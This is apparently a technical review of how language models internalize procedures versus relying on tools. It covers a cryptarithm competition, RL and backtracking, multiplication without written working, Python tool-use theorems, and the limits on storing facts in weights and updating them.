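The winning team found a way to answer cryptarithms with much less searching. Even when the code is unknown, a single equation shows which symbols repeat. For example, AB ? CC = CDD has the pattern ABCCCDD whatever symbols the puzzle uses, and under ordinary addition only 89 + 11 = 100 fits it. The team's program went through every pair of two-digit numbers under 22 operations and listed which combinations produce each pattern. According to Patel, the resulting catalogue has 4,205 patterns, each with a short list of candidates.

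The model memorized this catalogue during training. For a new puzzle, it recalls the candidates for each equation and starts with the equation that has the fewest. It then tests each candidate against the other equations. Each symbol must stand for the same digit in every equation, and each operator for the same operation. Without the catalogue, a puzzle with three operators can leave about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations to search.

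NVIDIA reports that the second- and third-placed teams also split their solutions between memorized structure and live calculation. For bit puzzles, the winners' model memorized another 5,238 valid rule sequences. All of this is level 2 internalization, because a program did the compute-heavy search once, before training, and the weights now store its results.

The winning entry scored 92% on the whole test, against a median of 85%, but that doesn't show that it solved most of the cryptarithms, which make up only 8.6% of the test. If it had matched Patel's solvers on everything else, it would have earned 89.8 points from those problems, and the other 2.2 would require solving about a quarter of the cryptarithms. This estimate is rough because the test has only about 500 problems, but a quarter would still be several times Patel's best result.

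The winning method still uses search, although Patel describes it as memorization and verification instead. The model tries recalled candidates in turn and backs up when they conflict, and the catalogue makes this search small enough to write down. Patel came close to a similar method. In one trial, the correct answer was among the top eight candidates on 71% of puzzles, and eight candidates would have fitted comfortably within the token limit. But the plan also required the model to derive each candidate step by step, which lowered the forecast accuracy to 20.5%. Although that would have been about three times the best score achieved, it was below Patel's threshold for going ahead, so the training never took place.

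Memorizing a catalogue of patterns works only if the patterns are few and recur, as they do in two-digit equations. Cryptarithms with ten-digit numbers would have far too many patterns to memorize, and those learned from two-digit equations would not apply.

### Reinforcement learning and backtracking

Reinforcement learning doesn't require written-out examples of search. The model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Wei and Kim (2026) proved in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that, in a simple setting, this teaches backtracking, while imitating perfect solutions doesn't.

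The setting is a maze with one fork and W branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch has K stages, and at each stage L parallel paths lead forward. A model trained only on shortest routes learns to keep going forward. If it reaches the end of a wrong branch, it has to retreat through all K stages. At each stage, one path leads back towards the fork and L paths lead forward again, and the model picks among them at random because its training never included a retreat. One wrong pick sends it back to the dead end, so the expected time to reach the target grows in proportion to W × L^K. A model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for arriving and a penalty for every step, learns to retreat directly, and its time grows in proportion to W × K. With three branches, ten stages and five paths per stage, and ignoring constant factors, the model trained by reinforcement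 learning takes 30 steps and the other takes about 29 million.

Wei and Kim also proved that a second model can learn to backtrack efficiently by imitating the first one's attempts. Imitation can therefore teach backtracking, but only if the examples include it. A lack of such examples doesn't explain the cryptarithm failure, because several of Patel's designs included them. The model in the proof is also much simpler than a transformer, since it chooses each move based only on the previous one.

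Experiments on real language models are consistent with this. *BODHI* (2026) inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into a half-finished mathematical solution and measured how often the model recovered. Models trained with reinforcement learning recovered more often than their distilled counterparts, by 4.2% to 7.4% for three models and by 29.1% for Qwen2.5-32B. But recovering from one inserted step is easier than managing a search with many open branches.

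Being able to undo moves isn't enough either. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) gave models this option in spatial puzzles. Weaker models used it often and finished more puzzles, but stronger ones rarely used it, and GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy fell by 5.8%.

On real cryptarithms, reinforcement learning had almost no correct answers to reinforce. The reward was between 0 and 0.004 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.74 on an easy version where the operator only joins two numbers together. Even with 32 attempts per puzzle, the model found a correct answer to only 5 of 40 puzzles. A stronger starting model or a gradual increase in difficulty might give training more successes to reinforce.

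### How far the cryptarithm result reaches

Patel proposes three questions to ask about a task before training a model on its solver:

- Does a procedure with no guessing solve a meaningful share of cases?
- Does what the model can see carry information about what is hidden?
- Does the untrained model at least attempt the right kind of step?

Cryptarithms fail all three criteria. The forward procedure solved 1 case in 659, a symbol's identity gives no information about its digit, and the untrained model ran out of tokens on 49 of 50 puzzles. Bit puzzles meet the first and third criteria.

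The questions take little effort to answer, but Patel derived them from the same nine tasks they are supposed to explain, so they remain a hypothesis. The winning catalogue also shows that the second question can easily mislead. Individual symbols carry no information, but the pattern of repeats carries a great deal, so someone who measured only the symbols would have dismissed the task. Similarly, an apparent limit of 50% on the hardest rules in the bit puzzles disappeared once another team found a better way to write the search down.

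The token limit may also have mattered more than Patel allows. The cryptarithm solver examines up to 3,000 assignments of digits before it chooses an answer, and a limit of 7,680 tokens leaves fewer than three tokens for each. Patel argues that the limit wasn't the problem, because the share of solutions that reached it varied between 1% and 87% across designs while accuracy stayed the same. But a solution can also stay under the limit by skipping the search. The final adapter typically wrote 486 tokens per cryptarithm and was nearly always wrong. Solutions that were cut off or that skipped the search don't show what a model could do with 100,000 tokens.

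To test whether the base model's unusual design caused the failure, Patel trained three other models on the same text. Llama-3.2-3B and gpt-oss-20b solved 1% of cryptarithms, and Qwen3.5-4B solved 4%. Two larger models with no training on the task did no better under the same token limit. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, solved 1 puzzle out of 20, and Nemotron-Super, with 120 billion, ran out of tokens on all 20. These results make it unlikely that the design was the cause. They provide little evidence about larger models with proper training, because every model Patel fine-tuned was small by current standards, had only a thin adapter and went through a single run per design.

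The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that copying a solver's written search can fail completely even when the model can do every individual calculation, and that the existence of a solver is a poor guide to whether copying it will work. It doesn't establish that a language model with a longer chain of thought would also fail at cryptarithms, or at searches in general.

### Two older attempts to sort procedures

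Two studies from 2024 tested which parts of a reasoning procedure a model can absorb. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all the text a model writes before its answer. They ran several multi-step methods on Llama-2-70B-chat, kept the final answers on which repeated runs agreed, and trained the same model to give those answers directly. The methods included Rephrase and Respond, which rewrites a question before answering it; System 2 Attention, which first removes misleading or irrelevant material; and Branch-Solve-Merge, which judges a piece of writing on several criteria separately and averages the scores. Results are given as percentages.

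| Method and task | Direct answer | Full method | After distillation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 4.69 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 0.93 |
| System 2 Attention, questions with a misleading hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 1.22 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 1.54 |
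| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | −0.01 |

A ratio above 1 means that the student did better than its teacher. This happened partly because the filter removed many of the teacher's mistakes, and partly through practice. On the last-letter task, training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, already raised accuracy to 69.5%. Distillation also cut the output from about 2,100 tokens per judgment with Branch-Solve-Merge to four.

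The methods that models internalized need few sequential steps. They clean up a question or combine judgments that don't depend on each other, and even the result of a long series of coin flips depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. In grade-school arithmetic, each step needs the result of the one before, and Yu and colleagues recovered none of the gain from written steps. Their training method was partly responsible. Only 56.8% of the GSM8K answers that the model trained on were correct, and the training removed all the written steps at once. Deng and colleagues removed the steps gradually and kept between 7% and 67% of the gain on the same benchmark, depending on the model.

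In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated the task of breaking a question into up to three smaller ones from the task of answering them. They trained Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5, on each task with GPT-3.5 as the teacher. GPT-3.5 scored 65.1 on GSM8K when it did both tasks. The score was 67.0 when the trained student replaced it only for breaking up the questions, and 49.0 when the student replaced it only for answering them.

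The GSM8K comparison makes the splitting look better than it should, because the student could already do it before training, with a score of 62.9. DROP, which tests questions about a passage of text, is more informative. On DROP, the student's splitting scored 47.1 before training and 55.2 after, compared with 55.7 for the teacher's, so training closed 94% of the gap. Training the student to answer lowered its score from 21.3 to 13.4.

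The skill of splitting questions also transferred between subjects. A student that had learned it on DROP scored 63.2 on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 answering, while one that had learned to answer on DROP scored 11.3. Wu and colleagues suggest that splitting a question is a general skill, whereas answering takes more knowledge than a small model can pick up from a few thousand examples. Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for DROP, where the passage contains most of the facts. They also noticed that the trained student sometimes answered one of the smaller questions and stopped, which may matter more on DROP.

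## Exact calculation and running programs

When Yu and colleagues removed all the written steps at once, the models lost the entire gain from those steps on grade-school arithmetic, which a calculator could have done immediately. A model can fail at arithmetic for three different reasons, so this result alone doesn't show that exact calculation will always belong outside the model. The calculation may need more sequential steps than a forward pass has. It may fit in a forward pass, but training may fail to find weights that do it. Or the model may have learned every step and still make a mistake somewhere in a long calculation.

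### Adding and multiplying in one pass

Adding two numbers and multiplying two numbers are both problems in TC0, so depth isn't the obstacle to either. Yuan and colleagues are therefore mistaken in listing multi-digit addition as too deep for a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

Their survey also argues that exact calculation is hard for neural networks because they compute smooth functions, whereas a carry flips abruptly when a column reaches 10. According to the survey, an error of ε in one step can therefore grow to L^k × ε after k steps, for some L greater than 1. But this formula gives only an upper limit. A network's error can stay far below it if the network rounds each intermediate result to a definite digit, which happens automatically whenever it writes a digit down.

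Membership in TC0 doesn't prove that a transformer can multiply either. The positive evidence comes from networks that learned to do it.

### Training a network to multiply without working

Deng and colleagues gradually deleted the written steps from GPT-2 Small's training examples. The table shows accuracy on pairs of numbers of equal length, with GPT-4 for comparison. GPT-4 had five solved examples in its prompt and no special training.

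| | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the written working, in tokens | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |
| GPT-2 Small, writing the steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on bare answers | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4, writing the steps | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

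The deletion schedule affects accuracy. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy was lower when Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of eight, and when they deleted from the end of the working instead of the beginning. The full procedure failed on eleven-digit numbers, but a version that had internalized only some of the steps was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing out the full working.

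The task was easier in this setup because the model reads and writes numbers backwards, starting with the units digit. Carries move from right to left, so the model can work out each digit after the ones it depends on, in a separate forward pass. A model that writes a product in the normal order has to account for the carries before it writes the first digit.

Bai and colleagues trained a smaller network in the same way, with two layers of four attention heads each, and worked out how it multiplies. In the first layer, a head picks out one digit from each number and stores information about their product at that position in the text. In the second layer, the heads collect the products needed for the next digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, these are units × hundreds, tens × tens and hundreds × units, plus whatever carries over from the lower columns. Two four-digit numbers have only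 16 digit products, and none of them depends on another, so two layers are enough.

A network trained only on answers had no such arrangement. It got about 81% of individual digits right, an average of six and a half out of eight, but nearly every product had a mistake in the middle.

Ordinary training can evidently find a solution, but it seems to need much more data or a much larger model than gradual removal does. GPT-2 Small reached 29% on four-digit products with ordinary training. Deng and colleagues also list results for MathGLM, a family of models built for mathematics. Without written steps, MathGLM with 100 million weights scored 80% on four-digit products and 56% on five-digit products. With 2 billion weights, it scored 95% and 90%. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that making the model bigger doesn't help therefore seems too strong. They based it on a 12-layer network that did no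 better, but they trained their networks from scratch on 80,800 examples, a tenth of the number that Deng and colleagues used.

### What current models can multiply

General-purpose models have become much better at multiplying without writing out the steps. In the four-digit test by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% and the later GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.7%, below its predecessor's 71.8%. The test doesn't show how these models do on longer numbers.

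These scores are rough. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through an outside provider but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves. The researchers also couldn't start the answer for OpenAI's models or Opus 4.6, which may have affected which answers they could count. Still, a rise from 33% to 98% is far larger than these uncertainties. The rise would fit with training having been the obstacle, although a change in size or design could also explain it. Progress without written reasoning is usually slower, and Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out.

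A small model can learn to approximate multiplication without learning to do it exactly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% right when both numbers had three digits. But its wrong answers across the whole set were off by an average of 1.1%, which is close enough for an estimate but not for something that must be exact, such as an invoice.

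When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. A random wrong digit would match 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine other digits share the correct digit's parity. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. The model seems to track a product's rough size and the parity of its digits more reliably than the digits themselves. The successful network that Bai and colleagues examined also separates digits by parity. It represents the ten digits as the corners of a five-sided prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd ones at the other.

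Tracking odd and even doesn't seem to be a necessary stage in learning to multiply, though. The Llama and Gemma models showed no sign of it. Qwen3.5-0.8B showed a weaker version of it (69.5%) than the larger Qwen model, but got more products right overall (60.8% compared with 56.4%).

### How slips add up

A model that writes out its steps can spread a calculation over many passes, but it must get every step right. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, a 1,000-step calculation succeeds about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

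| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Long addition partly follows this formula. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script. It still made occasional mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result wrongly.

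Many of the errors without code were at close carries, which are columns that add up to 9 or 10. The model carried a 1 when the column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Bie and colleagues found that a model's chance of failing at one close carry was largely independent of whether it failed at others, as the formula assumes. In random numbers, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has around 19 close carries. A model that handles 99% of them correctly will get about one in six of these sums wrong.

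The formula doesn't cover the other common mistake, which was to shift one number by a few places before adding. Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this kind. Bie and colleagues trace many of them to the way models group several digits into one token.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because longer calculations may make each step harder. GPT-4 got 77% of four-digit products right when it wrote the steps. If its error rate per token had stayed the same, it would have got about 66% at five digits, 43% at seven and 25% at nine. It actually got 44%, 3% and 0%. (The token counts come from GPT-2's training examples, so the forecasts are approximate.)

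But training can greatly raise accuracy per step. GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model, solved at least 99.5% of nine-digit problems by writing 246 tokens of working, which requires an accuracy of about 99.998% per token. At 99.9% per token, it would have solved 78% of the problems.

A model can also reduce errors by doing each step three times and taking the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this lowers the error rate per step from one in 1,000 to about three in a million, so a calculation of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.7% of the time, for three times the work. Voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time it meets the same carry. Bie and colleagues compared different carries, not repeated attempts at the same one, so their result doesn't show whether the model repeats its mistakes in this way.

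### Two theorems about tools

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer two proofs that a tool such as a Python interpreter lets a model reach solutions it couldn't reach with text alone, rather than only preventing slips.

One proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for every new input and the same string whenever the input is repeated. Suppose that a solution has to contain the oracle's output for some input x. A model that can call the oracle gets the string for certain. The same model without the oracle has to guess, so

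probability of the solution with text alone = probability with the tool × 2^(−m).

For a 256-bit string, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Lin and Xu count a solution as reachable if its probability is above a small threshold. A threshold between the probabilities with and without the tool therefore makes the solution reachable only with the tool.

The algebra is right, but it concerns missing information rather than difficult calculation. A random oracle has no formula, so no amount of thinking could produce its output. Lin and Xu describe it as an idealization of real hash functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published algorithm that a person can follow with pencil and paper. A model with a chain of thought can do the same in principle. For a short message, the algorithm takes roughly 50,000 operations on single bits. At 99.9% accuracy per operation, the chance of finishing without an error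 is practically zero, while at 99.999% it is about 60%. Hashing without a tool therefore takes many steps and is unreliable, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

The other proof concerns token budgets. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, whereas a model that writes out every check needs at least ten million tokens. The proof shows that for any budget, there is some problem that a model can solve by writing a program but not by writing out every check. However, the problem is chosen after the budget is fixed. A model with a larger budget could write out the checks for that problem and would fail only on a still larger one, so the theorem doesn't identify any problem that is too large for every budget.

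It also assumes that the program stays short as the problem grows, which depends on the task. To add two long numbers in Python, a model usually has to type them into the program, so the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of digits, as it does in written addition. The tool helps more with multiplication, because the usual written method takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers.

A further weakness is that the theorem compares methods and not answers. A text-only model counts as failing if it can't afford the same algorithm, even if it could get the answer another way. One of Lin and Xu's own examples, a geometry problem, shows how much this matters. Their model reduced it to the equation

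m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

and had to count the pairs of whole numbers m and n, each from 1 to 100, for which some x between 0 and 1 solves it. It wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and found 940. But the equation has a solution exactly when one of the two numbers is below 6 and the other is above 6. That gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs, and the proof takes a few lines.

### What Python added in practice

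Lin and Xu's experiment is better evidence for tools than their theorems are. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with Python, then tested it on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection at olympiad level. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. These are the pass@k results, in percent:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
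|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Python | 51.3 | 64.4 | 72.3 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Text only | 35.9 | 47.1 | 55.7 | 62.7 | 68.4 |

The text-only model needed more than 64 attempts to match what the model with Python achieved in four. With 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems (about 79) were solved only with Python, and 1.8% (about nine) only without it. A trained model may lose solutions by using Python when it shouldn't, although in theory it could ignore Python and lose none. Chance can also affect which group a problem falls into if either model solves it only once in several hundred attempts.

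The comparison may mix the effect of Python with the effect of reinforcement learning. The model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, but Lin and Xu label the text-only results simply as Qwen3-8B, the model they started from. They also trained a text-only model by reinforcement learning, but they don't report its results at 256 attempts. Part of the gain could therefore come from the training, though probably not the main part at 256 attempts, because earlier studies they cite found that reinforcement learning without tools often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k.

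Python helped with more than heavy calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the extent to which a standard algorithm could solve each problem. Even on the least algorithmic problems, the model with Python scored about 9 points higher at 256 attempts than the model without it. It sometimes used short programs to test a guess before trying to prove it.

The experiment doesn't measure internalization, because Lin and Xu didn't train a text-only model on the successful solutions and test it on similar problems. Some of the 79 added problems may have a short solution like the one for the 940 pairs, which a model could learn to find without Python. Others may need thousands of checks.

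### A bound on memorized sums

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) argue that small models need tools because they can't memorize enough arithmetic. Their example is judging whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ such statements. According to their bound, a model with near-zero error must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows at least as fast as M³, whatever the training method. For numbers of up to three digits, M³ is a billion. If the model can use a calculator, the required amount falls to zero.

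The bound treats addition as a table of unrelated facts, but a model that has learned to add columns and carry doesn't need a table. Kang and colleagues' claim that the bound holds for every training method can't be true for this task, because a developer could set a network's weights by hand to do column addition. That network would make no errors and store nothing about any training example. Even a table would need only one entry for each pair of a and b, or M² entries. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory uses simplified, idealized settings and is only a conceptual illustration.

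Their experiment can also be explained without the memorization theory. They asked two Llama models to check, step by step, calculations that add and subtract between three and ten three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-weight model got much worse as the calculations got longer, while the 3-billion-weight model stayed roughly level. Ten three-digit numbers can form about 10³⁰ different lists, so the larger model must have worked through the calculations instead of recalling the results. The smaller model's decline could just as well come from errors accumulating over more steps. Letting it write and run code removed most of the decline, which both explanations would predict.

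### Programs in weights, prompts and files

A model doesn't necessarily need an outside tool to run a program. The two-layer network that Bai and colleagues analyzed is in effect a multiplication program stored in weights. However, the network had to learn that program during training, and the researchers trained and tested it only on four-digit numbers.

Another possibility is to put the program in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Qiu and colleagues that a single transformer of fixed size can run any program it receives this way, if it is allowed to write a number of tokens proportional to the program's running time. Its weights then only have to contain a general method for following programs. In practice, training would still have to find such weights, and a program with a million steps would need about a million tokens, nearly all of them correct, whereas Python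 does a million simple steps in a fraction of a second.

A skill can also move out of the model and into a program. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), language models wrote programs for 27 control tasks, including playing Blackjack, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated robot walk. The model starts with a simple working program, runs it, looks at the score and rewrites it, and the system keeps the best version. The model's weights never change, and the finished program runs on an ordinary processor without the model.

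On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204 and those written by Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.728. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network for each task, averaged 0.656. Claude's programs ran the whole test in 96 seconds, compared with 147 for the PPO networks on a graphics card, but they took 23 hours to develop, compared with five for the networks. Five of the ten language models tested beat PPO. The PPO networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zheng and colleagues trained them with only one random seed, so a better-tuned version might close the gap.

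None of the 27 tasks is arithmetic, but the method suits exact calculation well. The language model doesn't internalize the calculation, since it would have to write the program again if someone deleted the file. But the program carries out the same steps on every run, and a person can read and correct it, whereas Bai and colleagues had to trace a two-layer network's attention heads one by one to find out how it multiplies.

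## Facts the model has never seen

A Python interpreter mostly does work that a model could in principle do by writing out the steps, but a search engine can return facts that no calculation would produce.

Once training is over, a model's answer depends only on its weights, its prompt and chance, because the model picks tokens partly at random. Call the answer A and some fact F. Mutual information, written I and measured in bits, is the amount that one thing reveals about another. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, gives

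I(F; A) ≤ I(F; weights, prompt, chance).

The answer can't contain more information about the fact than the weights and the prompt together do, because the only other input is chance, which is unrelated to the fact.

Suppose someone publishes a random six-digit code after the model's training cutoff. All million codes were equally likely, and the weights and prompt would be the same whichever one had come up. An unaided model therefore has one chance in a million of giving the right code, and more weights, layers, loops or chain of thought don't improve those odds. A hundred different guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the code, but the model has no way to identify the right one. A search result that contains the code adds the missing information, about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), to the prompt, and the model only has to copy it. An experiment can also supply a missing fact.

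Unlike the limit on serial depth, this argument doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, and it holds equally at levels 1 and 2. But it applies only to facts the model can't infer. A model can calculate the date of a future eclipse, and it can guess that a pharmacy that has closed at six for 20 years still closes then. Its chance of being right can't exceed the probability of the most likely answer, given everything in the weights and the prompt. That probability is one in a million for the code but may be above 90% for the pharmacy's closing time.

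### Four reasons a fact may be missing

| Why the model can't give the fact | Example | Could better training on the same data have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| It became true after the training cutoff | Last night's football score | No |
| It is private | The balance of someone's bank account | No |
| The training data contained more rare facts than the weights can store | The year a village choir began | Yes, at the expense of other facts |
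| The weights store it, but the model fails to recall it | A detail the model gives only when the question has a certain wording | Yes |

The only facts a given model could not have learned, even in principle, are those about events after its training cutoff and those in private data. A model of limited size can't hold every rare fact, but it could have learned any particular one. From outside, a failure looks the same whatever the cause, and a search tool may fix it (if the tool has access to any private data needed). A large gain from search therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't have learned the facts in training.

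### How many facts fit in the weights

Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on random or invented data, which it can't infer, and counting the bits it learns. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented biographies. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random sequences of tokens. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France), and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels.

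*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derives a storage limit for a very simple memory, a single d × d grid of weights that links each of p inputs to its own output. For large d, the limit is p log p = d²/2, which Barnfield and colleagues confirmed in a separate proof. Each link picks one of p outputs, which takes log₂ p bits, so the limit is 1 ÷ (2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits per weight.

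| Study | What the model stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, at least 1,560 of them | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
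| Giorlandino and colleagues | Links in a linear memory (theoretical limit) | 0.72 |

The estimates differ by a factor of five, but they come from different data and training methods. All are far below the 16 or 32 bits a computer normally uses to store a weight.

Basareh and colleagues argue that models can hold many more facts than earlier work suggested. In their experiments, the number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token). However, this result doesn't count the embedding table, which holds one such list for every entity. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, each naming one of 16,640 entities, for a total of about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that learned them had only 4,617 weights outside the table. Storing all the facts in those weights would take about 150 bits per weight, more than a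 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table. The table made up 99% of all the weights, and counting it lowers the figure to about 2 bits per weight.

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits. Each biography used by Allen-Zhu and Li gives a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a major (100) and an employer (263), which also determines where the person works. These facts take about 47 bits per person, so the model can store them for about 300 million people, ignoring the bits needed for names.

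Ordinary training would achieve much less. If the model sees each fact only 100 times, the estimate drops to 150 million people. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20, which would leave 7.5 million. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined, so large models probably struggle with rare facts as much because they seldom see them as because they lack space.

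Tests on real models also suggest that stored facts can't be compressed the way skills can. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models without search on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. At a given size, accuracy rose with later release dates by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning per weight. Given a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably name both the person's field and one real piece of their work.

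The strong link with size comes partly from how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes evidence against the pattern. The result on release dates is less exposed to this problem.

### Facts in weights and facts in a database

A model of fixed size can store only a limited number of unrelated facts. A network with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) settings. K unrelated facts with V possible values each can form V^K different lists. To be able to store any one of these lists perfectly, the network needs a different setting for each. So bP must be at least K log₂ V, and the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

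In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of this kind and compare the model it applies to with one that can query a database. They construct a transformer with database access that needs no extra weights as the number of people in the database grows. It only has to turn a question such as "Where was Kim Perial born?" into a query for that person's birthplace, then copy the result. The storage moves to the database, which still has to hold every fact.

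This proof is more convincing than Kang and colleagues' bound on memorized sums, because arbitrary birthplaces follow no rule that a network could learn instead of memorizing each one. When Houliston and colleagues made the facts depend on one another, smaller models could memorize them.

They also trained small models from scratch. The size needed for 95% recall from the weights rose roughly in line with the number of facts, while the size needed with a database levelled off. In a talk of the same title about the work, Odonnat (2026) says that models with a database at first memorized facts anyway. Once the dataset was large enough, they learned to write queries that also worked on databases they had never seen.

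Private facts can go into weights too, if their owner supplies them. *User as Engram* (2026) wrote up to 1,000 facts about a user into a model with 625 million weights. When each fact had its own rows in a table of weights, the best versions recalled at least 98% of the facts. In one version where the facts shared a table, recall fell from 68% with 100 facts to 35% with 1,000. Separate rows avoid interference because they work much like a database, and storage grows with every fact.

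### Whether updates remove the limit

A developer can extend a model's knowledge past its cutoff by continuing to train it on new facts, but it is difficult to do this without damaging what the model has already learned. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by writing 20 invented facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time, starting each update from the weights produced by the previous one.

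One of the facts was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers trained some models on two fixed versions of each statement, repeated many times, and other models on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The test questions were new. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

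After all 20 updates, the models had these scores on questions about the first 19 facts:

| Training method for every update | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation from answers written by a teacher that had the fact in its prompt | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

Retention depended on how the later facts were taught. In a separate test, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. Accuracy on the original fact was 44% to 48% when the ten were taught with varied examples, and 8% to 9% when they were taught with repeated statements. How the original fact was taught made no clear difference.

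The updates also made the model worse at other tasks. Even with varied examples, accuracy on a small set of general questions, mostly arithmetic word problems and exam questions, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Accuracy at using a new fact given in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. The model still did far better with a fact in the prompt than in the weights. On questions that required it to use the facts it had been taught, it scored about 46% unaided and 77% with the relevant fact back in the prompt.

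Some of the forgotten facts were still in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. The model still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training on it, typically keeping 69% of the initial increase in log probability. About 69% of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. This looks like a failure of recall, though they didn't show that anyone could recover the right answers.

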